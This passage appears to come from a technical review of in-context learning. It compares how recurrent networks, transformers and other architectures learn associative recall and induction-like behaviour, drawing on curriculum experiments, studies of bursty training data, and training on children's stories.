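In the first three rows, the model read the sequence in both directions, which ordinary language models cannot do. But the version that read only left to right did about as well, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on reading in both directions.

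The results show that the architecture could solve the task and that the failure came from how the models were trained. They give weaker support to the proposed cause, too little feedback. If that were the main problem, four queries per sequence should have helped, but they made no clear difference. Accuracy was also as low with 64 tokens as with 256, which suggests that the models never learned to store the pairs, rather than that distractors gradually erased them. Practice at short distances may instead have helped by giving the models an easier version of the task to learn first.

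Longer sequences required a more careful curriculum. With 256 tokens, training with random distances failed in all nine runs, but gradually increasing the maximum distance succeeded in four of five. With 512 tokens, the gradual schedule failed in all six runs. Boesch and Wee then increased the distance only while the model's accuracy stayed above 60%, and all six runs succeeded.

Most runs ended near either chance or perfect accuracy, so averages can be misleading. In the first row of the table, nine runs scored 2% and one scored 100%, for an average of 12%. The final scores don't show how quickly the successful models improved, so this split between runs isn't evidence of an abrupt change within a run. The split also isn't specific to recurrent models, since a transformer trained with varied distances and rotary position encoding, a common way of representing relative position, succeeded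 in only six of ten runs.

These are preliminary results from very small models. Boesch and Wee report that a similar curriculum also worked when they converted transformers with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters into recurrent models. The converted models could recall the tokens used in that training, but their accuracy on other tokens was at chance. They had therefore learned something narrower than an induction head as Olsson and colleagues define it, which copies arbitrary tokens. Recall-focused pretraining of language models likewise improved retrieval without guaranteeing a general skill.

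### Bursty data and the older recurrent networks

The experiments so far mostly used tasks that a model can solve only by using its context. With natural data, a model can often memorise the answer instead. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated which training data lead a model to use its context when both strategies work.

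Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character for the model to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could learn the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character's kind had already appeared three times, so the model could also copy the label from the context. A second kind also appeared three times, so that the model couldn't just choose the most common label. Natural text is similarly bursty, because a rare name that appears once in a document often appears again soon after.

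The test used two new kinds of character, with four examples of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in every sequence, so the weights could not provide the answer. Transformers did better on this test when more of the training sequences were bursty and when there were more kinds of character, each rarer. But they then tended to be worse at recalling the fixed labels from their weights. They did well at both when a few kinds of character were very common and most were rare, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, roughly like words in natural languages.

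Aoyama and colleagues later found that a skewed distribution plays a smaller role in forming induction heads. It mattered only when the text contained barely enough reliable repetition for the heads to form, not when repetition was very rare or very common.

Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM or a plain recurrent network, with 2 or 12 layers, and trained each version 15 times with different learning rates and schedules. Unlike the transformers, none of these networks did better than chance on new characters. They were also slightly worse than the transformers at memorising, so better memorisation does not explain the result. The comparison did not test how recurrent networks respond to the long-tailed distribution, because it used 1,600 equally common kinds of character, with 90% of sequences bursty.

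Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirteen architectures and obtained a different result. In their best runs, plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs learned to use the context when at least 90% of training sequences were bursty, and GRUs did so even at 50%. The only architecture that never learned to use the context was a convolutional network whose filters do not depend on the input.

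However, the three older recurrent networks failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attribute the networks' successes to lucky settings. RetNet succeeded in only 2 of 108 runs. If the LSTM succeeded that rarely, all 30 of Chan and colleagues' LSTM runs would fail about half the time, so their negative result doesn't rule out that the LSTM can succeed on rare occasions.

So recurrent networks can learn to use their context, but the older ones usually don't when trained on such data. The difference also isn't one between attention and recurrence in general. With 90% bursty sequences, Mamba learned to use its context as consistently as GPT-2, a transformer. RetNet rarely did, although it was among the best models at associative recall, where memorising was impossible. A model can therefore be good at using its context when it can't memorise the answers, and still learn to rely on its weights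 when it can.

### Sudden improvement on ordinary text

Lee and colleagues also trained the architectures, each with about 33 million parameters, on 5 billion tokens of simple children's stories and measured the in-context learning score throughout training. Most of the models improved abruptly at some point, including several without attention heads. The transformers and Mamba reached the best scores. So the sudden onset that Olsson and colleagues observed is also common in other architectures, at least on this kind of text.

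This leaves open whether induction is responsible. At that point in training, a recurrent model with a short convolution could learn to link and match tokens, but it could also learn to track a story's characters or the words related to its topic. The score cannot distinguish these possibilities. For example, S4 and H3 had almost identical scores, although H3 was better at recall and the other synthetic tasks. None of these experiments tracked an induction circuit through the training of a recurrent model or blocked it to see whether the transition still occurred. For transformers, the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues provides this kind of evidence, but only for a task that is itself induction.

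A better score also did not mean that the models could learn a new task from examples. Lee and colleagues gave them prompts containing labelled events, such as a girl hurting her knee and being sad, followed by a new event that the models had to label "happy" or "sad". Accuracy rose with the first few examples and then levelled off in almost every architecture. They believe the examples mainly taught the models to answer with one of the two words. When they swapped the labels, so that sad events were labelled "happy", most architectures failed to adopt the new rule, including the transformers trained on the stories. Only Hyena improved steadily as examples were added, up to five for each label.
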